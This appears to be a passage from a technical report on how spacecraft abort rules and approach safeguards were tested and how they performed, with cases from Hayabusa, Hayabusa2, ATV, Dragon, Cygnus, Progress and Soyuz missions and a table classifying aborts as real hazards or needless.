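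Overexposure was probably the greater danger. The camera's noise was about 1/17,000 of the strongest signal it could record, so an image half as bright as planned would still have been usable. In an overexposed image, many pixels reach the maximum value, which erases the differences between them that helped the software find the centre of brightness.

The team could still switch sets until 3 hours before impact, an hour before the impactor began to navigate for itself. Engineers had built and tested the commands for this switch, and had also prepared for a late separation from the flyby craft. Commands to steady the impactor would start when it detected the separation. Other commands would run at scheduled times and could catch up if those times had passed. The team could start these steps as late as 3 hours before impact.

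Until the encounter, the team could practise only on simulated comets, such as the Halley-like nucleus that Kubitschek shows alongside the real images of Tempel 1.

### Practising an escape in orbit

A failure of Europe's cargo ship would endanger a station that several countries shared. ESA therefore had to show its partners that the ship could move away from the station before they would let it approach.

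The collision avoidance test took place on 14 March 2008, five days after launch. Clark (2008), in *European space freighter checks avoidance feature*, reports that the ship was more than 16,000 km behind the station and moved away from an imaginary point. Controllers in Toulouse started the test by sending a "red button" command. The ship's independent monitor then shut down the normal controls and made the avoidance burn. The controllers had returned the ship to its normal computer after 98 minutes.

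About 60 controllers followed the test in Toulouse, according to ESA's *Jules Verne demonstrates flawless Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre* (2008). NASA staff sat at consoles beside them, and the American and Russian station control centres watched remotely. The partners then analysed the results themselves. The test was risky because a problem in survival mode would have made the ship very difficult to recover.

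The test showed that the ship could isolate its main controls, make the burn and recover. It did not show that the monitor would detect a dangerous approach, because a person had started the test. It also could not include the laser measurements used in the last 250 m, because there was no station nearby. John Ellwood, ESA's project manager, said afterwards that the team now knew it was "completely safe" to go to the station, but the test supports a narrower conclusion.

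The next two tests brought the ship closer in stages. According to ESA's *Jules Verne demonstrates key capabilities* (2008), it used satellite navigation on 29 March to fly from 39 km behind the station to 3.5 km. Controllers in Toulouse then ordered an escape. The station's management team met the next day to review the results and approved the second demonstration, according to Spaceflight Now.

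On 31 March the ship tested its laser navigation. It came within 20 m of the station, retreated, and then approached to about 12 m (ESA, *Jules Verne ATV approaches the ISS*, 2008). The crew sent the escape command at 16:52 UTC and the ship moved away, according to the log in ESA's *Jules Verne ATV Demonstration Day 2* (2008). At the final review on 2 April, the partners gave formal permission to dock the next day (*Jules Verne ATV given 'go' for docking*, 2008).

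This sequence let the partners decide after each step whether to stop the programme, using evidence from the same ship that would dock. The evidence was strongest for the ship's navigation and its response to commands. In both escapes, the ship had no faults when people ordered it to leave, and its main computer flew it away. The partners had not yet seen the monitor take over close to the station, or the ship fly the last 11 or 12 m.

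### Rocket and helicopter tests for Mars

Perseverance could not make a practice approach, so its team had to test parts of the landing separately. Swati Mohan, who led operations for its guidance and navigation, describes laboratory tests, simulations and field flights in JPL's *Tricky Terrain* (2021). In the laboratory, engineers exposed the equipment to vacuum, vibration and extreme temperatures. The simulations varied conditions such as wind and sunlight.

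In early field tests, the vision system calculated its position from a helicopter flying over different kinds of ground. A helicopter doesn't descend like a Mars lander, so in 2014 the team flew the system twice over the Mojave Desert on Xombie, a small rocket from Masten Space Systems that took off and landed vertically. The vision system found the rocket's position, other software calculated a new path to a safe landing point, and the rocket changed course to follow it. According to NASA, the results helped persuade the mission to adopt the system in 2016.

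Nikolas Trawny, a JPL engineer who worked on the rocket flights, said they "laid pretty much all remaining doubts to rest". That is fair for the basic method, but the flights took place before engineers had built the equipment that would go to Mars. In 2019 the team flew a copy of the final system on a helicopter over realistic terrain in Death Valley. No field test used the final system to steer a descending rocket, as an earlier version had done, and neither the rocket nor the helicopter could reproduce a fast parachute descent through Martian air.

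During the flight to Mars, navigators kept refining the spacecraft's path, and engineers checked the vision system's power and data. The system passed every test. These checks could show that the camera worked, but it would not photograph the ground at Jezero until the landing had begun.

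## What happened when abort rules were triggered

OSIRIS-REx touched Bennu with a calculated risk of zero, so its wave-off rule never had to stop a descent. Such rules did act on Japan's two asteroid missions and on several spacecraft visiting the space station. In most of these cases the spacecraft was on a good path, and the problem was in a sensor, in data from elsewhere, or in the safeguard itself.

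### Wrong heights at Ryugu

JAXA's Hayabusa2 spent almost a year and a half at the asteroid Ryugu and touched down twice in 2019 to collect samples. Two of its dozen or so descents below 1 km ended in an onboard abort, both times because of the lidar that measured the spacecraft's altitude.

On 12 September 2018, during the first touchdown rehearsal, Hayabusa2 stopped its descent at about 600 m and climbed away at 50 cm per second. JAXA's *Regarding Touchdown 1 Rehearsal 1* explains that the lidar could no longer measure the distance, probably because Ryugu's surface reflects so little light. The spacecraft needed a working height measurement to go much lower, as planned, but it was in no immediate danger. At about 10 cm per second, it was still 100 minutes from the surface, and signals took 35 minutes to make a round trip, so controllers could have stopped the descent themselves.

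Engineers adjusted the lidar's settings, and JAXA (2018) reports no further problems on the next descent, nine days after the abort. The spacecraft went down to 55 m on that descent and released two small rovers. It repeated the rehearsal in mid-October and reached 22 m.

The second abort came on 16 May 2019, at about 50 m, as the spacecraft was descending to drop a target marker, a reflective ball that it would later steer by. JAXA's *Asteroid explorer, Hayabusa2, reporter briefing* (2019) traces the abort to a precautionary change in the lidar's sensitivity. Hayabusa2 was flying more accurately than its designers had expected, so the lidar beam might hit the marker and produce too strong a reflection. Engineers had therefore programmed the lidar to change its sensitivity at 50 m, which it had never done at such a low height. Noise got into the data during the change, and the lidar gave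 a height that was much too large.

The software stopped the descent and began to climb, a response that JAXA calls a "normal abort" and uses for minor faults. This may have prevented a serious accident, because if the software had accepted the false height, the spacecraft might have kept descending when it should have slowed down. Controllers on Earth could not have intervened in time, since the spacecraft was about eight minutes from the surface and signals took 31 minutes to make a round trip.

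Engineers then found a way to change the sensitivity without picking up noise. JAXA's *The Pinpoint Touchdown* describes a second operation with almost the same plan. Two weeks after the abort, the spacecraft dropped its marker within 3 m of the intended point. The failed descent had helped the team choose that point. They had set the camera to photograph the surface during any climb, and the pictures showed a promising area near the crater that Hayabusa2 had made with an explosive impactor. JAXA reported no delay to its later plans, though it had little time to spare because Ryugu would be too hot for a landing after July.

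### Mismatched data at the station

On 22 February 2017, a Dragon cargo ship broke off its approach to the space station from about 1.1 km below it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). NASA's *SpaceX Dragon Rendezvous and Docking Waved Off for Today* (2017) says the ship's computers had detected an incorrect value in the data on its position relative to the station.

NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2017) attributes the error to a bad state vector for the station, sent to Dragon by radio. A state vector gives an object's position and velocity at a stated time, from which software can calculate where the object will be later. Dragon also received satellite navigation data from the station, and Spaceflight101's *Dragon Cargo Craft aborts ISS Rendezvous, New Attempt Thursday* reports that engineers suspected this data did not match the state vector.

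The abort put Dragon on a path around the station that allowed another attempt 24 hours later, and astronauts captured it the next day. NASA spokesman Rob Navias said the ship "did exactly what it was designed to do". That is accurate about the software, but any checks on the ground had already missed the wrong vector.

Cygnus had a similar problem on its first flight, in September 2013. Spaceflight Now reports that the ship made contact with the station early on 22 September and rejected unexpected values in the station's data. The ship and the station were using different time references for satellite navigation. Software can compare their positions only if both are for the same instant. A mismatch of one second would misplace the station by about 7.7 km, the distance it travels in that time.

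NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2013) says that the joint operations teams then called off the attempt. The decision was therefore shared between the software, which rejected the data, and the people who stopped the approach. Cygnus was probably still far from the station, since the radio link works within about 23 km of it.

A software patch was ready by the next day, and Dunn (2013), in *Longer delay for space station delivery mission*, quotes a NASA official calling it a "very small, simple fix". The approach path required a wait of at least 48 hours. But a Soyuz carrying new crew members was due on 25 September, so NASA and Cygnus's builder decided to let it dock first, and Cygnus arrived a week late.

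### Safeguards that stopped sound approaches

Russia's Progress cargo ships normally dock using the Kurs radar system. Cosmonauts can take over with TORU, a remote control system that relies on video from the ship. On 2 July 2010, Kurs was guiding Progress M-06M to the station, with TORU as a backup, when the ship's television transmitter interfered with TORU's radio link.

NASASpaceflight's *Russian Progress successfully docks with ISS at the second attempt* (2010) reports that when TORU lost its link, it issued the command "cancel dynamic operations", which shut down the Progress ship's motion control, including Kurs. The ship was on a passively safe path and passed about 3 km from the ISS, according to Jonathan's Space Report (2010).

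The command to cancel the approach stopped a working autopilot while TORU was only on standby. Cancelling would have made sense if a cosmonaut had been steering, because losing the link would then have left nobody in control. Controllers left TORU out of the second attempt, and the ship docked on 4 July. *Progress M-06M Updates* (2010) reproduces the findings of a Russian commission, which also blamed a button pressed on the TORU panel in the station. Later cargo ships had an extra block on the command.

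Two years later, Russia tested a new version of Kurs by undocking a Progress that had already delivered its cargo and sending it back to dock again. The new system aborted the approach automatically, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Does the new automated Russian space station docking system work?*. The ship stayed at a safe distance while engineers looked for the cause, and docked several days later.

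On 24 August 2019, the uncrewed Soyuz MS-14 waited about 100 m from the International Space Station, unable to lock on to its docking target (Spaceflight Now's *Soyuz docking aborted at International Space Station*). The station's commander, Alexey Ovchinin, sent the abort command after attempts with the main and backup systems had failed. NASA reported early signs that the fault was in the station's half of Kurs, the automated docking system, so three crew members moved another Soyuz to free a different port. MS-14 docked there just under three days late.

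In the most recent case, in September 2025, software on the Cygnus XL, a larger Cygnus, shut down the main engine early during two burns on the way to the station. NASA says engineers found a "conservative safeguard" in the settings and no fault in the engine. They made the fault detection less sensitive, according to Spaceflight Now's *NG-23*, and the ship arrived a day late. It was still far from the station when the burns stopped, so the risk was a missed delivery rather than a collision.

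People can sometimes avoid an abort by taking over early. Zak reports in *Progress MS-33 to re-supply the ISS* that when one of the ship's Kurs antennas failed to unfold after launch in March 2026, the station's crew guided it in with TORU. This was the same backup system that had spoiled a good approach in 2010.

### The escape burn that Hayabusa could not make

Hayabusa2's predecessor, Hayabusa, arrived at the asteroid Itokawa in September 2005. By the time it tried to land, it had lost two of its reaction wheels, which spin to turn a spacecraft without using propellant. JAXA's *Current Status of Hayabusa and Events Scheduled in November* (2005) says that the spacecraft was holding its orientation with the one remaining wheel and its chemical thrusters.

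During a rehearsal on 4 November, Hayabusa's onboard computer detected anomalous data at about 700 m. People still had time to act at that height, and JAXA sent the abort command from Earth. The first sampling attempt followed on 20 November. The times in the table come from JAXA's *Hayabusa Landed on and Took Off from Itokawa successfully* (2005).

| Japan time | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4:33 | | Controllers order the final vertical descent, at 12 cm per second |
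| 5:30 | 40 m | Hayabusa slows to 3 cm per second and releases its target marker |
| | 25 m | It stops and hovers |
| 5:40 | 17 m | It lines itself up with the ground and begins to fall freely; detailed data stop, as planned |
| About 6:10 | Surface | First contact, followed by a bounce |
| About 6:30 | Surface | Second contact; Hayabusa then stays down for about half an hour |
| 6:58 | Surface | It takes off on a command from Earth |

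Sometime after 5:40, Hayabusa's obstacle sensors detected a reflection. These fan beam sensors scanned the space under the two solar panels, each about 4.2 m long, because a tall rock could break a panel even if the sampling horn touched safe ground. If they detected an obstacle, the four thrusters under the body were supposed to fire and carry the spacecraft away, according to a description quoted by Lakdawalla (2005).

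Hayabusa's software decided to abort but did not make the escape burn, because the spacecraft was tilted too far. The software allowed the burn only if the spacecraft's orientation was within a set margin, so it chose to continue the descent as the safer course.

JAXA's account does not include a reason for the margin, but it may have been set because the thrusters are fixed to the body, so a tilted spacecraft pushes itself sideways as well as up. At a tilt of 30°, the sideways push is half the total thrust. Close to rough ground, that could drive a solar panel into the obstacle the burn was meant to avoid. The condition was reasonable, but it left Hayabusa with no way to escape. A rule to correct the tilt and try again might have worked, since half an hour passed between the start of the fall and the first contact.

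The abort did cancel the sampling. The software left the touchdown sensor off, so the projectile meant to knock material into the horn did not fire when Hayabusa landed. On Hayabusa2, detecting contact triggered both the projectile and the burn to leave. If Hayabusa's design was similar, cancelling the sampling also cancelled its normal departure. Hayabusa stayed on Itokawa, firing its thrusters for 15 milliseconds every second to correct its orientation, which was too weak to lift it off the surface.

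Controllers did not know that Hayabusa had landed when they sent the takeoff command. The landing happened while tracking was passing from a NASA station to a Japanese one, and as late as 21 November JAXA believed that the spacecraft had not touched the surface. After the command, Hayabusa went into safe mode, and controllers took two days to restore normal control. JAXA found no serious damage, though one heat sensor needed checking.

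For the second attempt, on 26 November, the team switched off the obstacle abort but kept the tilt condition. JAXA explains that the sensors had reported obstacles too easily in earlier descents, even at their shortest range. They detected something again during this descent, but Hayabusa continued, touched the surface and climbed away. That supports the view that the sensors were giving false alarms. However, the spacecraft developed a propellant leak soon afterwards, so the landing doesn't clearly show that ignoring them was harmless.

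### Real hazards, needless aborts and a blocked one

The table counts an abort as needless if, as far as anyone knows, the spacecraft was not heading for a collision. It includes the 2012 abort of HTV-3, the Japanese cargo ship that had stuck to the robotic arm. It leaves out MS-14, because a person ordered that abort.

| Case | What set off the response | Verdict | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTV-3, 2012 | Drift towards the station on departure | Real hazard | None; the ship was leaving |
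| Hayabusa2, 2018 | No height measurement | Needless at 600 m | A month until the repeat |
| Hayabusa2, 2019 | False height | Needless, but the bad data were dangerous | Two weeks until the repeat |
| Cygnus, 2013 | Mismatched time references | Needless; people made the final decision | One week |
| Dragon, 2017 | Wrong state vector | Needless, but the bad data could have become dangerous | One day |
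| Progress M-06M, 2010 | Lost link to a backup | Needless | Two days |
| Progress, 2012 | Fault in the new Kurs | Probably needless | Several days |
| Cygnus XL, 2025 | Oversensitive engine check | Needless | One day |
| Hayabusa, 2005 | Possible obstacle | Called for but blocked | Six days until the next attempt |

Dragon's abort can be called needless only in hindsight. Its computers had two apparently conflicting descriptions of the station's position and no way to determine how serious the error was. The ship could wait on a safe path and try again, so stopping meant a day's delay, while continuing might have endangered the crew. That difference justifies aborting at even a small risk. A spacecraft that occasionally aborts a station approach unnecessarily may therefore be working as its designers intended.

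This holds only when a delay does little harm. Most of Cygnus's week-long delay came from another ship's schedule, so the consequences of an abort can depend on things unrelated to the fault. A second attempt also achieves little until someone has found the cause. Cygnus would have rejected the same data again without its patch, and Progress might have lost its TORU link again.

Needless aborts can also do less obvious harm by leading teams to weaken safeguards. Engineers corrected the measurement and kept the rule at Ryugu, but with Hayabusa, Progress and Cygnus XL they disabled, blocked or desensitized part of the safeguard. Each of those changes was sensible given what had happened, but could make the spacecraft slower to respond to a real hazard.

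### Gaps in the record

Nine stops in 20 years are too few to estimate rates reliably. Eight of the nine took effect, and in one of those eight the spacecraft faced a clear physical hazard. Even if the eight were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of stops involving such a hazard would run from 0.3 to 53 per cent.

Public reports favour successes and failures too visible to leave out, so the published cases are not a random sample. An agency has to explain why a cargo ship has not arrived, but it need not explain a ten-minute pause at a hold point. Accounts of successful operations mostly describe the steps that worked and rarely reveal how close a spacecraft came to its abort limits. For example, People's Daily Online's *China's Tianwen-2 probe conducts first asteroid sampling* (2026) describes how the probe matched its asteroid's rotation from 30 m up on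 5 December 2026, then descended and collected material with brushes and gas.

No one can observe what would have happened without an abort. HTV-3 might have drifted clear of the station, and Hayabusa2 might have recovered from its false height reading a second later. Engineers can replay the recorded data in a simulator with the abort switched off, but the result depends on how well the simulator models the fault. Hayabusa's first landing comes closest to a real test, because the escape failed and the descent continued. The spacecraft hit the ground twice at 10 cm per second and survived, but this doesn't show that the sensor's obstacle detection was false.
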